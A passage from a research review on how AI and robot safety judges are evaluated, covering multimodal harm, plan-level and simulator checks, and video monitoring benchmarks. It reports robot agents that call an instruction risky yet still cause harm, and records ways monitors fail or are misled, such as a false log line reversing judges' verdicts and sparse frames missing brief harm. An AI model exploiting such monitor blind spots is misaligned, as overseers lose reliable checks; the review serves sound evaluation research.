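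The majority verdict could still have been more accurate than that. If three judges were each right 85% of the time and their errors were independent, they would all agree on about 62% of clips, and their majority verdict would be right about 94% of the time. The low unanimity therefore does not by itself show that the vote was poor. The inspection is stronger evidence, because a vote cannot correct a weakness that the judges share.

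The experts also had a narrower task than judging safety in general. Each clip came from a request intended to produce a harmful scene, and the experts counted the clip as harmful only if it showed the essential harm in that scene, so a clip that was harmful in some unrelated way would count as safe. This clear target probably helped the experts agree. Jiang and colleagues also trained them to consider speech, other sounds, visible actions, written text and the order of events, and not to guess what might happen after the clip ended.

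While building their benchmark, Pan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o check whether generated images and videos showed the intended content. The two models gave the same verdict on 92.4% of images and 88.7% of videos. Kappas calculated from the published counts are about 0.71 for images and 0.66 for videos, slightly lower than the 0.78 and 0.71 the paper reports. The models were checking content, not harm, but the results suggest that models agree less about video than about still images.

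### Composed harm

Composed harm appears only when parts that are each harmless alone are combined. For example, a short video might show the front of a house with the name Cole on the letterbox, while a calm voice on the soundtrack says, "Think carefully before you give evidence on Friday, Mr Cole."

The picture could come from an estate agent's website, and the sentence could be a lawyer's advice. Together, they tell Mr Cole that someone who knows where he lives may want him to stay silent. Changing either part removes the threat:

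| Picture | Soundtrack | Threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Cole's house | The advice about giving evidence | Yes |
| Mr Cole's house | A description of the kitchen | No |
| The entrance to a court | The advice about giving evidence | No |
| The entrance to a court | A description of the kitchen | No |

A tester might use one judge for the picture and another for the soundtrack, and count the video as harmful if either judge flags its part. This method cannot classify all four videos correctly. If one judge flags the house or the other flags the advice, the method catches the threat but also flags a harmless video with the same picture or soundtrack. If neither judge flags its part, the method misses the threat. At least one judge has to consider the picture and sound together.

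Jiang and colleagues tested composed harm in requests to video generators. A request could contain text, images, sound and video, and they counted how many of its parts were harmful alone. Of their 11,024 harmful requests, 1,450 had no part that was harmful alone. However, composed harm in a request may not lead to composed harm in the resulting video. For example, two harmless inputs could produce an openly violent video, and a judge could recognise the violence from the picture alone.

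Another 7,224 requests mixed harmful and harmless parts, which the researchers call diluted harm. In one experiment, they kept the harmful part fixed and added harmless parts. Recall fell from 79% to 60% for Qwen3-Omni, a general model, and from 73% to 56% for a trained safety classifier. A judge grading a long video might similarly miss a brief harmful scene, but this experiment covered only requests.

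The researchers also trained their own classifier to compare the risk of the whole request with the risk of its parts. For composed harm, training penalises the classifier unless its score for the whole is at least 0.2 above its highest score for any part:

penalty = max(0, 0.2 + highest score for a part − score for the whole)

This penalty does not ensure the right verdict. If the classifier scores each part 0.02 and the whole request 0.22, the penalty is zero, but the classifier still passes the request because the cut-off for flagging is 0.5. Jiang and colleagues therefore also trained it on the correct label for the whole request. Adding this penalty, and similar ones for diluted harm and harmless combinations, raised recall on their benchmark from 71% to 76%. Further training on explanations and types of attack raised it to 86%. The final classifier wrongly flagged 8.55% of 550 harmless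 requests. Because the classifier screens requests, these error rates may not hold for generated videos.

### What frames and transcripts leave out

Testers may convert a recording into still frames or a transcript because some judges cannot accept video or sound, and because processing the whole recording costs more. As with agent logs, the judge cannot recover evidence that the conversion leaves out.

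Some of the available measurements show how accurately transcripts preserve the words. Pan and colleagues ran speech recognition on their artificial speech, and the transcript matched the original text exactly for 98.4% of recordings, or 95.2% with added noise. They then corrected the mismatched recordings until every transcript matched. Clear artificial speech is easier to transcribe than several people talking over one another, so errors are probably more common in ordinary recordings. An exact match also doesn't show whether the tone of voice changed the meaning of the words.

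The loss from withholding a whole type of material is harder to isolate. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, six classifiers that could accept only some of the material caught between 9.72% and 59.58% of the harmful requests. A classifier designed for video caught the fewest. About half of the requests contained no video, so if it could assess only requests with video, it could catch at most about half of the total. It would still have caught only about one in five of the requests with video. Its low result therefore came from both missing material and errors on the material it could assess.

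The closest measurement of how the number of frames affects a judge comes from the test of phone agents, in which judges did better with more screenshots until the images became too small. The test measured task completion, so it doesn't show how much harm a judge misses in sampled video.

The chance of missing a brief event does follow from arithmetic. If an event is shorter than the gap between frames and can happen at any time, then:

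chance that a frame captures the event = length of event ÷ gap between frames

Eight evenly spaced frames from a one-minute video are 7.5 seconds apart, so a shove that lasts 1.5 seconds has only a 20% chance of being captured. Sampling one frame per second would capture it. Robot videos have the same problem, since a harmful contact may last only a moment.

A still frame that captures the event may not be enough, because it does not show the direction of a movement. Transcripts can also leave out background sounds, who is speaking and how they speak. The examples below are plausible losses that have not been measured.

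| What the judge receives | Harmless original | Harmful original |
|---|---|---|
| A frame of a person's hand on someone's back at the edge of a railway platform | The person pulls them away from the edge | The person pushes them off |
| Two frames of the same drink, eight seconds apart | Nobody touches the drink | Someone adds a drug between the frames |
| The transcript "Stop, that's enough" | A guest speaks while someone pours tea | A person cries out in pain |
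| The transcript "I'm sure you'll do the right thing" | A friend offers encouragement | A stranger makes a slow, menacing remark |

In each row, the judge receives the same material for both originals, so it cannot tell them apart.

Conversion can also lose the timing that links picture and sound. Suppose a video shows several people in turn while a voice says "That one next", threatening whoever is on screen at that moment. Without timestamps, the frames and transcript would not identify the target, even if the frames showed everyone and the transcript had every word right. Adding timestamps to both would preserve some of this information if a frame was taken close enough to when the words were spoken.

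A tester could measure these losses by giving the same judge the full recordings and the converted versions, then comparing both sets of verdicts with labels from people who watched and listened to the originals. If those people also worked from frames or transcripts, they would miss the same evidence the judge missed, and close agreement between their labels and its verdicts could hide the loss.

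## Robot plans judged as text

Testers can judge a household robot at several points between an instruction and its result. If someone asks the robot to clear the stove, a language model may first reply in words, such as "I'll move the pan". It then writes a plan as a list of steps. A controller converts each step into motor commands that set the speed, force and path of the arm, and the arm's movement changes the room.

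| Level | What a judge assesses | Example of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Words | The robot's reply | Agreeing to hurt someone |
| Plan | The list of steps | Leaving a knife where a child can reach it |
| Motor commands | Speed, force and path | Swinging the arm into a person |
| Outcome | The room during and after the task | Hot oil on the floor |

A harmless instruction can lead to an unsafe plan, and a robot can still carry out a safe plan badly. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, give the example of the instruction "Place down the knife, a child is nearby." A judge that considered only those words would find nothing wrong. But one plan leaves the knife on the table, within the child's reach, while another puts it in a drawer. Even with the second plan, the robot's arm could drop the knife on the way. The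 survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a set of tests that scores perception, planning and execution separately, which helps testers find where a failure began.

### One plan in four kitchens

Suppose the robot's plan is "pick up the pan, place it on the table". Whether the plan is dangerous depends on facts that are not in its text.

| Pan | Who is near the table | Likely result |
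|---|---|---|
| Cold | Nobody | No harm |
| Cold | A toddler | No harm |
| Hot | Nobody | The pan may scorch the table |
| Hot | A toddler | The toddler may touch the pan and get burned |

Under a policy on injuries to people, only the last case is dangerous. The plan has the same wording in all four cases, so a judge that receives only the plan cannot tell them apart. As with identical agent logs, its recall and specificity sum to 100%, however capable it is.

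A more capable model might sensibly reply that it needs to know the pan's temperature, but a tester who accepts only "safe" or "unsafe" will not record that answer.

Zhang and colleagues deal with this problem in DESPITE, a set of 12,279 planning tasks, by attaching conditions to actions. For the pan, the rule could be:

placing the pan on the table adds 1 to the danger count if the pan is hot and a child is near the table

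Software works through the plan step by step, updating the state of the room and checking each condition against it. The software classes a plan as safe only if it achieves its goal and the danger count is still zero at the end. The same plan can therefore pass in one kitchen and fail in another, but repeating the check in the same kitchen always gives the same verdict.

### Grading prompts borrowed from chat

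In 2024, robot studies often reused grading prompts written for chat answers, with small additions about code or the actions a robot could take. They also relied on evidence that judges agreed with people when grading chat answers, which does not show that a judge can work out what will happen when a robot carries out a plan in a room.

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used a prompt of this kind but also checked the judge against people and a simulator. The prompt assigns GPT-4o the role of an impartial judge and lists the robot's permitted actions and a few rules, such as that the robot must find an object before picking it up. The judge receives the instruction, the robot's plan and, for most tasks, a reference plan, but no description of the room.

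The benchmark has 450 hazardous tasks, none of which requires the judge to identify a hazard on its own. In 400 of them, the instruction itself is dangerous, such as putting a fork in a toaster that is switched on. The judge decides only whether the plan would succeed, and success counts as harm. The other 50 tasks come with a written safety requirement, such as turning off a burner within two steps of turning it on, and the judge also decides whether the plan meets it.

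For 300 of the dangerous instructions, Yin and colleagues also ran the plans in a simulated home and checked whether objects ended up in the specified state. They tested nine robot systems that used GPT-4 in different ways. The table shows the share of dangerous tasks that each method counted as completed.

| Robot system | According to the judge | According to the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Lota-Bench | 38% | 60% |
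| PCA-EVAL | 17% | 36% |
| KARMA | 47% | 47% |
| ProgPrompt | 68% | 51% |
| MLDT | 69% | 54% |
| Average of all nine | 41% | 41% |

The simulator and the judge give the same average rate, but they rank different systems as most dangerous. Lota-Bench has the highest rate in the simulator but only the sixth highest according to the judge. The two methods must have given different verdicts on at least 22% of Lota-Bench's tasks.

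The simulator can also be wrong. Yin and colleagues note that its unstable physics can make a sound plan fail, for example when objects collide unexpectedly. That might explain why ProgPrompt and MLDT did worse in the simulator than with the judge, but not why Lota-Bench did better. For Lota-Bench, either the judge rejected plans that worked or the simulator's goal conditions were too easy to meet.

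The judge agreed more closely with people. In a study with 1,008 human ratings, its verdicts matched the human ones 91.89% of the time on detailed instructions, 90.36% on more abstract ones and 90.70% on tasks with safety requirements. Yin and colleagues do not report kappa. If between 40% and 60% of the plans for the detailed instructions succeeded, 91.89% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.83, which is high.

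But the human raters read the same kind of text as the judge. Their questionnaire showed the instruction, the robot's steps and, for most tasks, a reference plan. They did not watch the plans run. The study is good evidence that GPT-4o judges plans much as people do, but not that its verdicts match what would happen if a robot carried out the plans.

### Mapping actions and objects to harms

Huang, Ding and colleagues (April 2025) replaced the model judge with fixed rules in *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents*. They report that model judges were unreliable in their preliminary experiments and attribute this to bias, but they give no figures, so their result cannot be compared with the 90% agreement in *SafeAgentBench*.

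Their method uses eight kinds of household hazard, including fire, poisoning, falls and choking. It checks a plan in three steps:

1. It looks up each action in a list that links actions to hazards. Pouring cleaning fluid straight onto the floor, for example, creates a risk of slipping.
2. It looks up the properties of each object after the last action. A stove that is still on is a fire hazard.
3. It marks the plan as safe only if neither list produces a match.

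The second step matters because a plan made up of ordinary actions can still leave a hazard behind. In Huang and colleagues' tests, hazards in the final state were much more common than hazardous actions.

The hot pan example shows a limit of this approach. The formal definition allows the safety of an action to depend on the state of the room, but the mapping links hazards to the action itself. "Place the pan on the table" is the same action whether the pan is hot or cold. The check on the final state could include a rule about hot objects, but it would flag the pan even in an empty house unless the rule depended on both the pan and the toddler. The check would also miss a burn that happened while the robot was carrying the pan if the pan had cooled by the end.

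Huang and colleagues do not report comparing their rules with human labels on the same plans. However, they asked people to judge plans in an earlier experiment, which allows a rough comparison for two systems based on GPT-4. People found hazards in 16.3% of one system's plans and 15.5% of the other's. The rules later found hazards in 16.1% and 10.1%. These figures are weak evidence that the rules are valid, because the two experiments may have used different tasks and similar averages can hide disagreements about individual plans.

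### SAFEL and the four parts of a safe plan

A robot can produce a dangerous plan for several reasons, and a single verdict does not distinguish them. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAFEL, which tests four abilities separately. Its 942 scenarios use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal language that defines each action by its preconditions and effects.

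In one scenario, the user asks the robot to boil water, but a live wire is lying on the floor beside the kettle. The robot should unplug the wire first. SAFEL divides the problem as follows:

| Ability | What the model must do | How SAFEL grades it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Accept this request, but refuse one intended to cause damage | Compares the answer with the expected one |
| Understanding the goal | State that the kettle should be on and the wire no longer dangerous | Counts how many expected conditions the model includes |
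| Predicting effects | Work out what an action requires and what it changes | Compares the conditions with a reference definition |
| Ordering actions | Unplug the wire, fill the kettle, then switch it on | Runs the plan in software that tracks every condition |

Models did much better at refusing than at the later parts. The first two columns of results below come from scenarios with malicious commands, and the last comes from ordinary requests with a hidden hazard.

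| Model | Malicious commands refused | Score for predicting effects | Plans completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.3% | 55.3% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 97.2% | 54.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.8% | 38.2% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.1% | 0.8% | 0% |

Llama 3.2 3B refused more malicious commands than any other model but could hardly describe the effects of an action. A tester who judged only its words would think it very safe. These results are relevant to judges because a judge that reads a plan has to predict each step's effects. They do not measure how well the models would judge plans, since writing correct PDDL is a different task. A model can also lose marks for a reasonable definition that differs from the reference.

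A plan can fail without being harmful, so the failure rate for plans is not a harm rate. Of o1's plans, 55.25% failed. Grammatical errors accounted for 12.25 percentage points of that, and missing steps, which could include steps unrelated to safety, accounted for 34. The ordering test also gives the model the desired final state. In the kettle scenario, that state specifies that the wire must no longer be dangerous, so the model only has to remove a hazard it has already been told about.

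Son and colleagues' evidence for their grader mostly concerns the scenarios. GPT-4o wrote about 4,000, and software repaired or discarded those that broke the rules of the planning language PDDL or had no valid plan, leaving about 1,400. Two annotators then reviewed each remaining scenario, and the researchers dropped any on which the two disagreed. They also recreated some scenarios in a household simulator. They did not report comparing the final verdicts with people's judgements of the same plans.

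If a scenario is correct, the software's verdict follows from its rules. But Son and colleagues acknowledge that automated checks cannot guarantee a scenario makes sense in ordinary life. If the scenario's writer forgot to record that the pan was hot, the software would pass the dangerous plan every time.

### The case for judging plans as text

Judging a plan as text requires no robot or simulator, and it can stop a dangerous plan before anything moves. A simulator or camera detects a burn only after a real or simulated person has touched a hot pan.

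A text judge can also account for hazards that a simulator does not represent. The simulator in *SafeAgentBench* has no "wet" state, so it cannot record that a robot has made the floor slippery, but a judge can recognise the risk from the words "pour water on the floor". Zhang and colleagues describe a delivery robot that interrupts a church service. The robot causes no damage or injury, so a check of object positions would find no problem, but a person who read the plan could recognise the interruption as one.

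Fixed rules share some of these advantages. *SAGE* (2026) checks each step before a robot carries it out, without using a language model. It raised the share of successful steps by about 11 percentage points for a planner with no other safeguards. However, it checks whether an action is possible, for example whether a cupboard is open before the robot puts something inside. Placing a hot pan beside a toddler is possible, so this kind of check might not prevent it.

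Yin and colleagues tested a GPT-4 filter that read the task, the completed steps and the next step, and stopped the robot if it classified the next step as unsafe. The filter blocked some dangerous actions, but it also rejected many safe tasks and gave almost no benefit on the tasks with safety requirements. Its prompt had no separate description of the room, which may partly explain its poor performance.

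A text judge is most useful when the plan states the fact that determines whether it is safe, such as that the robot will put a fork in a working toaster. It can also screen plans for a person to review, if it can answer "not enough information".

### When a description of the room helps

Giving the judge a description of the room along with the plan can help with the hot-pan problem, but how much it helps depends on what the description contains.

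| Description | Can the judge decide? | What the verdict tests |
|---|---|---|
| There is a pan on the stove. | No, because the temperature is missing | Very little |
| The burner under the pan has been on for ten minutes. A toddler is standing by the table. | Yes, if the description is accurate | Whether the judge can infer the danger |
| The pan is dangerously hot and could burn the toddler by the table. | Yes, if the description is accurate | Whether the judge accepts the writer's conclusion |

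The second description fills the gap because it gives the judge the relevant facts and lets it decide whether the plan is safe. The first adds no relevant facts. The third already identifies the hazard, so any mistake in the writer's assessment will probably reappear in the verdict. If the robot's own vision model wrote the description and missed the toddler, both the plan and the verdict would depend on the same mistake.

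DESPITE gives some indication of how often written descriptions are faulty. A language model wrote the tasks and their danger rules, and 18,219 tasks passed automated checks. Human reviewers then rejected 5,939 (32.6%) for problems such as questionable logic, incomplete rules or implausible settings. The rejection rate was 55.1% for tasks based on social norms. The reviewers' standards were strict, but automated checks alone would probably have left many unsuitable tasks in the benchmark.

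A good description also has to include the fact that decides whether the plan is safe, without drawing attention to it. *CAPSafe* (2026), which tests whether models can judge an action from its surroundings, reports that scenes in one earlier benchmark contained an average of about four objects and a single hazard. A toddler is easy to notice in a list of four items, but a real kitchen may contain hundreds, and whoever writes the description has to choose which ones to mention.

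Irrelevant detail can also make danger harder to recognise. Zhang and colleagues added 2 to 64 unnecessary actions to the descriptions of 50 tasks. The share of plans that avoided danger fell by an average of 10.9 percentage points across seven models. For GPT-5 mini it fell by 24.4 points, although the model could still achieve nearly every goal. The models were writing plans rather than judging them, so judges might lose more or less accuracy. Even so, testers should not assume that longer descriptions are better.

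An image can replace some of the choices a writer makes when describing a scene. In *EMBGuard*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave models an image of a scene and a proposed action, and asked whether the action was risky. They varied the scene and the action separately. Watering a plant is dangerous if there is a power strip underneath, but harmless if there isn't. Moving the power strip instead of watering the plant is also harmless.

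On 329 real-world images, the best of 11 general open models was right 49.7% of the time, about what guessing would achieve on a balanced set. It was right 71.8% of the time on a separate set of generated images. A judge that is given the deciding fact may therefore still fail to recognise it or connect it with the action. An image can also leave out the deciding fact, since a hot pan can look exactly like a cold one.

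Even an accurate description may be out of date by the time the robot acts. The toddler could enter the kitchen after the judge has approved the plan, or the pan could cool while the robot does something else. A judge could check the description again before each step, but it would still have to predict the step's effects. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) instead checks for harm in the simulator after every step.

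## Robot actions judged from video or simulator state

A simulator stores the position of every object, so a tester can let the robot act and then check for harm with code, instead of asking a model to predict what a plan would do. *Look Before You Jump In* does this with LBJ-Bench, a set of 91 hazardous and 12 safe scenes in which a robot arm works at a kitchen table. In one hazardous scene, the instruction is "Close the microwave" and a cat is in the path of the door. GPT-6 Astra said that closing the door was risky when asked about this instruction, but when it controlled the arm, it planned to avoid the cat and still hit it with the door.

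Twelve of the 20 robot controllers tested were vision-language model (VLM) agents, general models that receive camera images and choose from a short list of motions, such as picking up an object. The other eight were vision-language-action models (VLAs), which convert images and an instruction directly into arm movements. None of the hazardous tasks can be completed safely, so the only safe behaviour is not to carry them out.

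### How LBJ-Bench detects harm

Each hazardous scene has a task goal, which is the state the instruction asks for, and a harm condition, which is the state that counts as harm. If the instruction is to put a tissue box on the stove, the goal is that the box rests on the burner. The harm condition is that the box rests on the burner while the burner is on. Software checks both conditions after every step and gives one of three results:

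- Harm, if the harm condition held at any step, even if the robot later stopped or refused.
- Safe refusal, if there was no harm and the agent declined because of the danger.
- Failure in all other cases, such as when the robot could not grasp the object.

Checking only after each step would miss some brief harm. Each step covers about 25 smaller updates of the simulated physics, and a closing door can hit an animal and knock it away within one step, so the software checks for contact after every update.

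The language model GPT-6 Luna decides only whether an agent refused because of danger or for a practical reason. It receives the instruction, the agent's last actions and the agent's reply, but not the image. It matched the majority view of three people on 98 of 100 refusals, with a kappa of 0.94. GPT-6 Luna is also one of the twelve agents tested, but its mistakes as a judge can only move an episode between safe refusal and failure, so they cannot change the harm rate.

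### Testing the harm conditions

The researchers first left the robot idle in all 103 scenes, and no scene reached its goal or its harm condition. They then edited the simulator to put each scene into its goal state. The software reported harm in all 91 hazardous scenes and in none of the safe ones.

Leaving the robot idle can reveal faults in the simulation. With the physics engine's default friction, a bottle lying on its side rolled 26 cm, and six scenes reached their harm conditions without the robot moving. The researchers corrected the friction and also had to rewrite the standard test for whether one object is on another, because it never counted tall objects such as wine bottles as placed.

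Forcing the goal tests only whether the software detects the harm the designers intended, not whether it would detect a robot knocking a glass onto someone's hand while reaching for something else.

Three people also watched videos of 100 episodes from the hazardous scenes. Their majority judgment matched the software's on 98 (kappa 0.96). In one disagreement, a bottle stuck out over the edge of a cabinet by only a few millimetres. In the other, the robot's arm hid a tissue box beside a lit candle, and the viewers assumed a contact that the simulator had not recorded. The simulator data was probably better evidence than the video in both cases.

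The viewers had a description of the harm and only had to decide whether it occurred, so their agreement is good evidence that the software applies the researchers' definitions correctly, but not that the definitions are right. In a separate check of the definitions, the same three people judged, for each scene and each version of its instruction, whether carrying out the instruction would endanger a person, an animal or property. They answered yes for all 364 hazardous combinations and no for all 12 safe ones.

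### Recognising a risk and acting on it

The researchers also asked each VLM agent whether the hazardous instructions were risky, without letting it control the robot. Ten of the twelve agents called more than 87% of the instructions risky, but only two, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, safely refused in more than 70% of episodes when they controlled the arm. The table gives results for five of the agents.

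| Agent | Instructions called risky | Safe refusals | Harm | Safe scenes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% | 86.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 8.3% |

A tester who graded only the answers would rank GPT-6 Luna above Claude Fable 5.2, although Luna caused harm more than twice as often. The answers are also weaker evidence of understanding than they seem, because the researchers asked this question only about hazardous instructions. An agent that called every instruction risky would have scored 100%.

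Reading the agents' written thoughts would not have revealed all of the harm either, because in 48.7% of the 1,224 harmful episodes the thoughts never mentioned the victim or identified the hazard. Harm was most common when only the image showed the hazard, occurring in 49.7% of those episodes, compared with 25.2% of episodes where the original instruction stated it. A judge that reads only the instruction would therefore have the least evidence in the scenes where these agents most often caused harm.

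### Low harm and low ability

Qwen3-VL-235B caused the least harm of the VLM agents mainly because it could rarely do the tasks. It completed only 8.3% of the safe scenes, which involve similar actions with nothing at risk, such as putting a knife in an empty bowl. Safe scenes also reveal when an agent refuses everything, because it would complete none of them.

VLAs have the same problem, and they cannot refuse in words, so the researchers counted a VLA as declining if its gripper touched nothing and stayed within 3 cm of where it started. Only the released version of OpenVLA did this, in 4.4% of hazardous episodes. It also completed none of the safe scenes, so its stillness is weak evidence of caution.

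The researchers then trained three VLAs on demonstrations that contained the actions and objects from the tests but no hazards. All three became better at the safe tasks and caused more harm.

| VLA | Harm before training | Harm after | Safe scenes completed before | Safe scenes completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 1.1% | 11.0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| π0 | 2.0% | 13.8% | 0% | 33.3% |
| π0.5 | 19.0% | 34.6% | 19.4% | 38.9% |

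The VLAs were probably never cautious, and their harm rates probably rose because training made them able to complete more of the dangerous tasks. The harm rates alone could also suggest that training made them less cautious.

Dividing the harm rate by the completion rate would not fully correct for ability, because the safe and hazardous tasks differ in difficulty. Twelve safe scenes are also too few to measure ability precisely. Pairing each hazardous scene with a safe version that requires the same movement would allow a better comparison.

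### Harm that the final state hides

A robot can complete its task and still cause harm that a check of the final state misses. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues) gives the example of a robot that has to put an apple on a plate and finds that the plate is stained. If the robot puts the apple down first and then wipes the stains away, it would pass a check for an apple on a clean plate, even though the apple had touched the dirt.

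*IS-Bench* avoids this by linking each safety condition to a step in the task. For example, the plate must be clean before the robot puts the apple on it, and the robot must turn off the stove after using it. The benchmark has 161 household scenarios with 388 risks. The software checks about a quarter of the risks before the relevant step and the rest afterwards.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely | "Before" conditions met | "After" conditions met |
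|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 33.8% | 16.7% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 42.5% | 30.3% | 90.5% |

Both agents did well on conditions that apply after a step, many of which a tester could also check at the end. They did poorly on conditions that apply before a step, and later actions can hide those failures. Checking only the final state would therefore tend to make these agents look safer than they were. Both models are old, so the figures do not describe current agents, but the stained plate would cause the same problem with any agent.

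Low ability can distort these figures too, because they include only safety conditions that the agent's own actions triggered. When Lu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B an explicit list of the conditions, it met 100% of the "before" conditions it triggered but completed only 1.8% of the tasks, so it had probably triggered very few conditions.

Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, found a similar problem in BEHAVIOR-1K, a large set of simulated household tasks. Its standard score is the share of a task's goals that hold at the end. In one example, a robot put three appliances in a cabinet but did not close the door, so it met three of four goals and scored 0.75. It had also dropped one of the appliances, a mixer, which did not affect the score. The researchers' adjusted score gives no credit for a goal if the robot mishandled the object:

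adjusted score = goals achieved without a safety violation ÷ all goals

The dropped mixer lowers the score to 0.50. Leaving an object, such as a mug, tilted more than 30 degrees also loses the credit.

Across 20 tasks, however, the adjustment lowered the average score of the best VLA, RLC, only from 0.256 to 0.239. In 17 of the tasks, RLC committed violations involving the objects it was meant to handle, but its score fell in only seven. In the other ten, it had often failed the relevant goals anyway, so it had no credit to lose. A second VLA, Comet, averaged 4.8 violations while cooking bacon, but its score was 0.057 with or without the adjustment. Subtracting a safety penalty from a success score can therefore fail to reflect harm done by a robot that also fails its task.

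Rasouli and colleagues also tried giving credit for leaving nearby objects, such as a chopping board, in place. This rewards a robot for doing nothing. In the cabbage-cooking task, RLC met none of the original goals but scored 0.389 under this method, and an idle robot would have scored about 0.56. They also counted violations separately, which avoids both problems, though a robot that fails early still has fewer chances to cause harm.

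### What the simulator state leaves out

The harm conditions in LBJ-Bench describe dangerous arrangements of objects, not injuries. The simulator does not model temperature or breakage, its flames are only visual effects, and its water consists of 13 small spheres. If the robot puts a hot pan on a baby, the software records the contact but does not simulate a burn. Whether the pan is hot depends on how the designers set up the scene.

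The researchers started with 57 types of household hazard and kept 17 for LBJ-Bench. They removed some, such as theft, because a robot arm on a table could not cause them, and others, including gas leaks, chemical burns and burning clothes, because the simulator could not represent them. A robot with a harm rate of zero on LBJ-Bench could still be dangerous in any of these ways.

As with state checks for software agents, the software also misses any harm that its developers did not anticipate. If a robot refuses to place a knife near a baby but breaks a glass on the way back, LBJ-Bench records a safe refusal. A model judging from video could detect the broken glass without a rule for it, if the video shows it.

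### Detecting danger in video

*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could warn of danger while watching household robots. It used 438 videos, some recorded in a simulator and others generated by the video model Veo 3.1. People marked when the robot first moved towards danger, when harm became very likely (the point of no return) and when the harm occurred. The models watched each video in two-second windows and answered with either the time of the danger or "Safe".

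The best time for a warning was between the first move towards danger and 0.2 seconds before the point of no return. The table leaves out warnings that came after this period but before the harm.

| Judge | Any warning | Too early | At the best time | No warning before the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 97.0% | 53.9% | 22.1% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.6% | 66.9% | 14.8% | 9.6% |
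| GPT-5.1 | 75.1% | 37.9% | 13.9% | 29.2% |

InternVL3.5-8B gave a warning in 97% of the videos. Every video contains a hazard, so a judge that always raised the alarm at the first frame would reach 100%, and the benchmark cannot measure specificity. In more than half of the videos, InternVL3.5-8B raised the alarm before the robot had moved towards danger. This suggests that its specificity would be low and that it might often stop a robot during ordinary housework.

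The timing categories depend on human labels, and annotators initially disagreed about the times. Two annotators' times for the first move towards danger differed by an average of 1.09 seconds, and their times for the point of no return by 0.80 seconds. Pu and colleagues had 238 videos with conflicting labels annotated again to reach a consensus. Even so, one category boundary is set 0.2 seconds before the point of no return, a smaller interval than the annotators' average initial disagreement about that point. The figures for whether a judge gave any warning do not depend on these times.

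Pu and colleagues built a monitoring system that samples more frames after a first sign of risk. Raising that rate from one to five frames a second increased its score for timely warnings only from 23.5 to 25.0 out of 100, and ten frames a second gave 24.9. The system took an average of 3.1 seconds to respond. That delay could be too long to stop a robot from hitting someone, though it does not matter when a judge grades a recording.

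A judge that moves around a home must also find the hazards. *HomeSafeBench* (2025) has models explore simulated homes and report dangers. The best model had an F1 score of about 35%, while a human inspector reached 98% on a subset. A model could score low because it never looked at a hazard or because it did not recognise it.

### False text beside the video

A robot's software often produces a log as well as a video, and a judge given both may rely more on the log than on the frames. Zhao and Yang (2026) tested this in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, using clips of a robot losing progress on its task. They added one false line stating that the robot was advancing, and compared its effect with that of a neutral line about how the camera recorded the frames.

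Zhao and Yang first had to check that the judges were responding to the movement. Of the 120 clips that showed progress, 97 came from the start of an episode, compared with three of the 120 that showed a loss of progress, so a judge could guess the answer from clues such as the robot's starting position. They also showed each judge the frames in reverse order, which turns a loss of progress into a gain, and counted only the clips that the judge read correctly in both directions.

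| Judge | Clips read correctly | Verdicts reversed by the false line | Verdicts reversed by the neutral line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 16 (17%) | 7 (7%) |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 74 | 17 (23%) | 3 (4%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 32 (35%) | 0 |

The false line affected GPT-6.1 Sol the most, although the neutral line never changed its verdict. On the 56 clips that all three judges had read correctly in both directions, the effect fell to about 2 percentage points for Gemini but was still 16 points for Qwen and 21 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

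A warning that the log might be inaccurate cut GPT-6.1 Sol's reversals from 32 to one, but it can also lead a judge to ignore a correct log. Gemini was about 12 percentage points more accurate on clips of lost progress with a correct log than with a neutral line, and adding the warning eliminated that benefit. Zhao and Yang recommend leaving the log out when the judge has to assess something visible.

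The study concerns progress rather than harm. A false line such as "the cup is safely on the table" might affect a safety judge in the same way, but researchers would need to test this. The result adds to the evidence on software agents, where selective but true statements had no clear effect on a judge. In this study, the statements were false and the judges had frames that contradicted them.

### How well people label robot video

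People can also disagree about what a robot video shows, even after training. In *RoboJudge* (2026), a study of judges for generated robot videos, annotators scored videos from 1 to 5 on physical realism and on whether the robot followed its instruction. They trained in four rounds of 100 practice videos, with feedback on their disagreements. Exact agreement rose from 32.8% in the first round to 52.9% in the last, and agreement within one point from 76.2% to 92.1%.

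This is much lower than agreement on LBJ-Bench, probably because the questions differed. The LBJ-Bench viewers decided whether a specific event had occurred, while the *RoboJudge* annotators rated a general quality on a five-point scale. A tester who wants dependable labels could ask whether the pan touched the child's hand instead of how dangerous the movement looked.

Generated videos used in safety tests need to be checked for realism. If a generated robot's arm stretches by 20 cm to reach a child, the video shows an injury that the real robot could not cause. People removed physically impossible videos from *HomeSafe-Bench*, so the benchmark's quality depends partly on how well they recognised such videos.

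Measuring the robot's movement can help. Le Thien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorM*, built a check called KIVA for generated videos. A trained model estimates the positions of the robot's joints in each frame. Software then tests whether the distances between connected joints match the real robot's dimensions and whether any joint moves too abruptly:

length error = largest difference between an estimated distance and the robot's known distance

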